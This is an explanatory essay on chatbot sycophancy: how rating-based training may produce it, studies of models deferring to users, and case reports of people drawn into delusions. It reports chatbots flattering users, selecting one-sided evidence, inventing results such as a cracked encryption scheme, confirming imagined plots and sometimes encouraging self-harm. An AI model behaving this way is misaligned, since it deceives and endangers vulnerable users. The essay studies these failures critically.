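The best-known explanation for sycophancy is that chatbots learn it from the people who rate answers during training. A rater sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues made this case in 2023, after finding that five assistants shifted their replies towards whatever view the user expressed.

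Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot initially supports the user in half of its answers, and raters prefer the supportive answer 60% of the time, or by odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the odds of a supportive answer grow by a factor of 1.5 to the power *k*, where *k* is how hard the developers push for high scores. The trained chatbot supports the user 60% of the time if *k* is 1, and 88% of the time (odds of about 7.6 to 1) if *k* is 5. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar formal proof that training amplifies sycophancy when answers that endorse the user's beliefs tend to score higher.

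In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the chatbot was praising almost any idea. Cheng and Reshidi note that the company partly blamed giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Ratings might encourage chatbots to give selective evidence even when raters care about accuracy. A rater who checks an answer listing five benefits of coffee will find that they are all true, and will mark the answer down only if they think of what is missing. Many of Enke's participants failed to allow for missing numbers even when they knew exactly how the computer had chosen the ones they saw.

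Raters can't be the whole cause, though. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied Google's PaLM models and versions trained on example answers to follow instructions. Sycophancy increased with model size and with this instruction training, which doesn't use raters' preferences. Some models even agreed with sums that they could otherwise recognise as wrong.

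### Requests for help and answers that nobody checks

Chatbots may also favour the user's view because they treat a request for help as a request for support. Batista and Griffiths suggested something similar, and two results fit this explanation. Dubois and colleagues found that models are far more sycophantic when a user states an opinion than when the user asks a question about it, and the Pander Scores rise when the user assigns a task. Neither result proves the explanation. A confident statement also gives the model more information about what the user believes, and the model might respond to that alone.

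In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, users seldom know how good a chatbot is on their particular subject, so they judge it partly by its answers. Suppose a user expects the answer to be 0, and the evidence points to 10. A highly reliable model might give the evidence 80% of the weight and answer 8. A less reliable model should be more cautious, and might give it 40% of the weight and answer 4. An answer further from what the user expected is therefore a sign of reliability, so a company whose model is weak on a subject gains by having it exaggerate.

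Checking works against the weaker model, because the truth tends to land further from its answers. If *R* is its remaining uncertainty divided by the better model's (measured as variances), each check of a truthful answer lowers the logarithm of the user's odds that the chatbot is as good as advertised by an average of

½ (*R* − 1 − ln *R*)

In the example, *R* is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and a check typically cuts those odds by about 36%. Flattery can therefore be advantageous when users mainly check answers that surprise them. In the model, no pattern of checking makes honesty the best strategy.

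This could explain why companies make flattering chatbots even though Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't want extra flattery. It also predicts that flattery will disappear on subjects where a chatbot is as good as advertised or where its answers carry almost no information. But Cheng and Reshidi have no data on how users check answers, or on whether any company reasons this way. Their model also concerns how far an estimate moves, which is closer to the Pander Score than to the selection of evidence.

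### Treating the user's opinion as evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that chatbots favour the user's view mainly to please the user. They argue that a chatbot revises its answers based on whatever is in the conversation, and gives the user's opinion more weight than an unsupported opinion deserves.

Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5), and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models chose that answer more often when the endorsement came from the user than from a neutral third party, and more often still when it came from experts, reference works or lookup tools. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a reliable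 source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. If that effect came only from seeking the user's approval, it should have been smaller when the user couldn't see the answer.

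This doesn't rule out ratings as the original cause. Training on ratings could have taught a model to give users' opinions too much weight, and it might still do so when no user will see the answer. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that praise and moral approval depend on the same parts of a model as factual sycophancy, so different kinds of sycophancy may have different causes.

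If they are right about factual claims, users can count their own opinion twice. A user states an opinion, the chatbot treats that as a reason to believe it, and the answer leans the same way. The user assumes the chatbot reached its view independently and takes the answer as further support. Users in the Princeton model make the same assumption.

One result suggests that chatbots shouldn't be ranked by a single test. Claude Sonnet 5 was among the most resistant commercial models in *SPINE*, but in Shapira and colleagues' test it adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5. Half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct, so a high rate isn't always a fault. A chatbot may also resist repeated pressure to accept a clear falsehood but still accept a plausible answer to a hard exam question.

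### Asking instead of telling

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a user's wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements that varied in confidence and wording. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two language models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

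The chatbots' replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and their replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the scale. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than those with "I believe", which drew more than plain statements.

The researchers then tried several ways to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. The table shows how much each one cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from the published estimates.

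| Change | Odds divided by |
|---|---|
| A separate model rewrites the statement as a question | 5.4 |
| The same model rewrites it as a question, then answers | 2.6 |
| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 1.9 |
| The model rewrites "I believe" as "the user believes" | 1.3 |

The last row covers only first-person statements. Rewriting worked best when the answering model received only the question, perhaps because that left out how strongly the user felt.

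Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scale. The graders looked for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, matching the user's preferences and seeking validation. A neutral question gives a chatbot no opinion to agree with, so its reply is unlikely to score badly. None of the five items directly measures whether the reply left out evidence against the user's view.

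A question can also favour one side. Cheng and Reshidi open their paper with two imagined users who ask about intermittent fasting. One adds that it is well documented, the other that it is mostly a fad, and each gets an answer to match. Leung and Urminsky's participants had the same problem with their search terms. Users who want a balanced answer probably need to leave out their opinion as well as phrase the prompt as a question. UK AISI's own summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, adds that the researchers used artificial prompts and single replies, so the benefit of asking a question may not last through a long conversation.

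### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also train a model to stand by its answers. In 2023, Wei and colleagues did this with artificial examples and found that models repeated the user's opinion less often. The training worked best when they left out examples containing claims the model couldn't judge.

Training a model to be less sycophantic may teach it to ignore users altogether. Ma, Zou and colleagues tested four small open-weight models for this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should ignore the unsupported suggestion and accept the evidence.

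Before any extra training, the models gave up correct answers between 17% and 74% of the time and corrected wrong ones between 54% and 64% of the time. The researchers then trained them to resist pressure. In the worst case, a Llama model on a fact-checking test gave in 33 percentage points less often but also accepted good evidence 54 points less often. The training made Qwen3-8B, which had been the hardest model to sway, give in more often on all four tests.

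Training for both goals at once improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and test, although Ma and colleagues stress that the conflict between them can persist. The Llama model, for example, gave in 47 points less often on questions about little-known people and works, and accepted evidence 13.5 points more often. The problem is worst when developers train only for resistance, and a model trained that way would score well on a test that measures only resistance.

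Shapira and colleagues found a similar conflict in leading models without retraining them. Instructions against sycophancy made the models follow both users and reliable sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87). Claude Opus 5's resistance seems to extend beyond users, since it adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

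The researchers also examined two open-weight models for the cause of sycophancy. They set to zero 1,000 of the models' billions of weights, chosen from those that most supported it. The models then followed users less but also accepted fewer good corrections, while their general abilities hardly changed. About a third of the 1,000 weights also turned up in a search for those that help a model learn from reliable sources. Because the overlap is only partial, training might be able to separate the two behaviours, but simply suppressing sycophancy is likely to weaken that learning too.

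### Whether any remedy changes the evidence

The researchers tested question rewriting, retraining and weight removal only on models, so the results don't show whether these methods would give users more accurate beliefs or more suitable levels of confidence.

Experiments with people have tried simpler changes. Batista and Griffiths told a chatbot to contradict the user's guess. This lowered people's confidence, but only about half as many found the rule as with random triples. Naveed and Fain's "objective" instructions made a chatbot more accurate in automated tests, but people's average confidence rose about as much as with the other versions. Leung and Urminsky came closest to changing the evidence itself, with a chatbot that gave broader information than people had asked for. However, they measured which way people's opinions leaned, not whether those opinions were right.

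Every remedy above tries to improve the chatbot's choice of evidence, whereas in the random-sequence condition the chatbot didn't choose the triples. Rewriting a statement as a neutral question could stop the chatbot from tailoring evidence to the user, because the prompt would no longer reveal the user's belief. But the chatbot could still offer 8-10-12 because it is the obvious example, which wouldn't help someone who had guessed "going up in twos".

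In a closer equivalent, ordinary software would draw the evidence at random and the chatbot would explain it. This is easy for restaurant reviews, since a program can pick ten and the chatbot can summarise them all. It is much harder for a question such as whether coffee is good for you, because someone first has to decide which studies the software should draw from.

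## Chat logs and case reports of delusional beliefs

Batista and Griffiths write that chatbots can produce "delusion-like epistemic states", meaning beliefs that have moved far from reality. Their experiment produced nothing so extreme, as they acknowledge, because every triple fitted the true rule. Someone who finished the task sure that the rule was "even numbers going up in twos" had a theory that was too narrow but right about the even numbers.

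The stronger wording fits people outside the laboratory who came to believe over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that they had broken the internet's encryption or awakened a conscious machine. Evidence about them comes from chat logs, journalism and psychiatric case reports.

### How a delusion differs from a wrong guess

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". By that definition, the guesses in the Princeton experiment were nearly the opposite of delusions, because people's confidence fell sharply when random triples contradicted their guesses. Those who used the default chatbot stayed confident, but they may have seen little that contradicted their guesses, so we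 can't tell whether their beliefs were fixed or just untested.

Odd beliefs are fairly common among people who are well. Mehta and colleagues note that clinically significant delusions differ in how much they preoccupy a person, how convinced the person is and how much distress they cause. Of these, the Princeton study measured only conviction, and the belief was a guess that people held for roughly five minutes. Psychosis can also include hearing voices, disorganised speech and trouble functioning, so Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" to the popular "AI psychosis".

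In a footnote, Batista and Griffiths make the narrower claim that their mechanism offers "an account of belief maintenance" consistent with cognitive models of delusion. This claim is easier to defend because their analysis starts with a user who already has a hypothesis and doesn't try to explain where strange ideas come from. But false beliefs last in their model because the user never sees a counterexample, which doesn't explain why delusions last even when people do see counterexamples.

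### Allan Brooks and the formula that wasn't

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory he had developed with it. He gave the whole transcript, more than 3,000 pages, to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The table groups the main steps by kind of influence.

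| What happened | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| Brooks asks about pi, then remarks that physics uses too few dimensions. ChatGPT calls this "incredibly insightful". | Praise |
| Eight hours in, he asks whether he sounds delusional. ChatGPT says no and lists people without degrees who changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. | Selective evidence |
| ChatGPT reports that a simulation based on the theory has cracked standard encryption. | Invention |
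| Brooks warns security agencies and experts, and almost nobody replies. ChatGPT puts this down to how serious his findings are. | Explaining away contrary evidence |
| ChatGPT says that a security agency is probably watching him. | Invention |
| He skips meals, sleeps less and uses more cannabis. | Strain and drug use |
| He describes the theory to Google's Gemini, which puts the chance that it is true close to zero. | Contrary evidence from another source |

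The list of famous people comes closest to the Princeton mechanism. It named successful people without degrees and left out everyone whose theories failed, so it could encourage Brooks, who had not finished high school, without containing any false statements. But his case involved hallucination as much as sycophancy, and the invented results probably mattered more than the list. A successful attack on encryption would have been far stronger evidence than any list of geniuses, and Brooks didn't have the expertise to see that it had never happened.

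He was not looking only for agreement, since he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and Futurism quotes him telling the chatbot to "be honest". But he asked the same chatbot in the same long exchange, so its reassurances were much weaker evidence than 50 independent opinions would have been.

Brooks's friends didn't provide an independent check either. He sent screenshots to his best friend of 20 years, who replied "You might be onto something!" and was soon caught up in the story himself. Accounts of such cases often describe isolation, but Brooks was sharing the chatbot's claims with other people.

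Gemini's response ended the episode. Brooks had given it the whole implausible story in one message, with no earlier encouraging replies for it to follow. Greater scepticism doesn't explain the difference, because when the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of his conversation with ChatGPT, both continued much as ChatGPT had.

Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks says he had smoked it for decades without trouble. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional, but first saw him in July, after he had given up the belief. Brooks gave it up once he heard a credible second opinion, which makes it look less like a fixed delusion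 and more like the overconfidence in the Princeton model, though far more damaging.

Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, so he has a stake in how people understand his story. The transcript is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but weaker evidence of his state of mind.

### Chat logs from nineteen people

Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, while others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The model was GPT-4o for 81% of the messages where the researchers could identify it. Mehta and colleagues analysed messages from the same 19 people.

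The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They then used a language model to check every message against the codes. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages according to one passage of the paper and more than 80% according to another.

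These percentages may be too high. When the researchers checked 280 randomly chosen pairs of messages and codes, the language model applied the code in 49 cases, but most human raters did so in only 25. The sycophancy category is also broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do.

None of the codes directly measures whether a chatbot selected facts that suited the user. The closest code is "dismisses counterevidence". One user brought articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the idea of a conscious chatbot, and the chatbot dismissed them. This case differs from the Princeton model because the user had seen the contrary evidence and the chatbot argued against it.

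About half the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved AI sentience. Several began as fiction. One person who was writing a screenplay with a chatbot became attached to a character and then developed romantic feelings for the chatbot playing it. In the number puzzle, by contrast, nobody forms a relationship with the source of the triples.

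After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to express it.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages in the logs, and one participant died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. They also encouraged some users' violent thoughts towards others, though the paper gives two different rates for this, 17% and 33%.

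The study can describe such conversations but can't show how they differ from ordinary ones, because Moore and colleagues left out logs with no evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots call everyone's ideas momentous, the 37.5% figure does little to explain why these 19 people got into trouble.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In a much larger study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to rate and summarise the conversations instead of having people read them.

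The study looks for "disempowerment", which includes users being led into false beliefs or letting the chatbot make their moral judgements and personal decisions. The category closest to delusion is severe "reality distortion potential", in which the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or presents made-up information. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

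In a typical severe case, a user suspected that colleagues or a government agency were watching them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". The user then added more people to the plot and asked again. Most summaries describing moderate or severe reality distortion showed this sort of escalation. Users often asked "am I crazy?", much as Brooks had, but rarely tested their beliefs in any other way.

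Sharma and colleagues found that Claude distorted reality mostly by validating what users already believed, and rarely by fabricating information. This seems to support the Princeton view that agreement is a separate danger from hallucination, but a chatbot that writes "CONFIRMED" about an imaginary plot is also presenting a falsehood as fact. The finding shows that the false ideas usually came from the user, but it does not show that Claude misled people by selecting true evidence.

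These rates are quite uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but even a few mistakes matter when severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The model also had access only to the conversation, so it couldn't check whether a user who complained of being stalked was right. The 0.048% could also be too low, because it would leave out people who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it to Claude.

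A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 250 conversations each, so a small number of people could account for many of the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. That figure is a fair illustration of scale, but not an estimate of how many people become deluded.

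Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company would not notice the problem from satisfaction scores. The finding also fits the explanation that chatbots learn sycophancy from people's ratings.

### Accepting a belief and sympathising with a person

A chatbot can validate a frightened user's feelings ("that sounds terrifying") without accepting the delusion ("you're right that they are following you"). Psychiatrists aim to respond this way, and some call it non-collusive empathy. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) scored separately how far chatbots validated the user's feelings and how far they accepted the delusion.

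The researchers had a language model play 30 invented users, whose details came from 40 real case reports. Each user became more distressed over 16 turns and eventually talked about suicide, self-harm or hurting someone else. In one version of the conversation the user also had a delusion, such as that the chatbot was a god, and in the other the user was only distressed. Another language model scored the replies, and people checked a sample of the scores.

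When the user had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with it to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of turns, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%. The models recognised distress about equally well whether or not it was part of a delusion, but when it was, the weaker models were much less likely to suggest professional or other support, by a factor of up to 4.5.

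This failure to suggest help was associated with how much of the delusion the chatbot had already accepted, not with how warmly it had responded to the user's feelings. Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment, where one-sided facts shifted political opinions and praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If both results hold, a company could make its chatbot safer without making it cold.

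The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because human raters agreed well about whether a reply confirmed a delusion (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about whether it validated emotions (0.40). Random measurement error hides real relationships, so emotional validation might matter more than it appears to here. The simulated users also had no beliefs to change, so the test measures what chatbots write but not how their replies affect people.

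The low rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that chatbots need not go along with delusions. The best-known cases date from 2025, and most of the identifiable messages in Moore and colleagues' logs came from GPT-4o, which Aquilina and colleagues did not test. Still, 16 turns is short compared with the conversations in these cases, such as the more than 5,000 exchanges between Brooks and ChatGPT.

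### What psychiatrists and support groups have reported

In 2025 Morrin and colleagues published a typology of delusions involving chatbots. Aquilina and colleagues adapted three themes from it and a related study: a spiritual revelation or mission, a sentient or god-like AI, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Brooks's belief in his formula doesn't fit neatly into any of them, although his mission to save the world's computer security partly resembles the first. The typology sorts delusions by content, which is a poor guide to cause. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, but nobody thinks the machines of the day caused their illness.

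Individual case reports give more detail about how an illness developed. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for advice about himself. Within eight weeks he had severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He contacted several politicians, then voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

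Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and doctors found no sign of drug use or physical disease, which makes some other explanations less likely. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But bipolar disorder often first appears in early adulthood, sometimes without any family history. Mania makes people restless, talkative and full of plans, so the eight weeks of intense chatbot use could have been partly an early symptom.

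The Pulitzer Center describes "Jim", who had a past heroin addiction and diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, but had never experienced psychosis or mania until he talked to the chatbot Grok. Sidse Olsen and colleagues, including Østergaard, found 38 patients already in psychiatric care whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have harmed them.

The largest collection of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, which had about 200 members in January 2026, including Brooks, a moderator, according to Michigan Public (2026). According to a Guardian article from 26 March 2026, quoted by Irish Tech News, the group had gathered stories from 22 countries, including accounts of 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests.

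We can't tell from these numbers how common the problem is. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, about 70,000 ChatGPT users would have one every year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have been talking to a chatbot at the time. So ninety hospitalisations don't prove an increase. They don't show that the problem is small either, because most people who are harmed may never hear of the group.

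### Creating delusions or drawing in people who are becoming ill

Some researchers think chatbots and users build delusions together, each reinforcing the other, as in *folie à deux*, where two people come to share a delusion. The main reason to take this seriously is that some of the users had no psychiatric history. Brooks began with a question about pi, and it was the chatbot that announced the broken encryption and told him to warn people. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, chatbots endorsed delusions more often than users did, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

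Others think that people who are becoming ill are drawn to chatbots, which then supply the theme of an illness that would have developed anyway. A chatbot is available at any hour and will discuss a grand theory for as long as the user likes, which someone in the early stages of mania might want. Television and radio have also featured in delusions without necessarily causing them. Mehta and colleagues add that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a more sceptical chatbot might not have changed the outcome.

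A middle position is that the strain of heavy chatbot use makes vulnerable people ill or worsens an illness they already have. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre says that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with earlier mental health problems, but can occur without them. He says they typically involve hours of use in place of sleep, food and human company. Vasan similarly described Brooks's chatbot as an accelerant that turned a spark into a fire. This seems the most plausible reading of the cases so far, but it is also the hardest to refute, because almost anyone who becomes ill can be called vulnerable afterwards.

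Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional to test whether chatbots cause delusions, but health records could help. If chatbots create delusions, first episodes of psychosis or mania should become more common as heavy use spreads, including among people with no known risk factors. If chatbots only draw in people who are already becoming ill, first episodes should stay about as common while more patients mention chatbots. If chatbots make existing illnesses worse, episodes should last longer or lead to more hospital stays among heavy users.

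Such a study would need records of how much each patient had used a chatbot and what the chatbot had written, most of which the companies hold. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.
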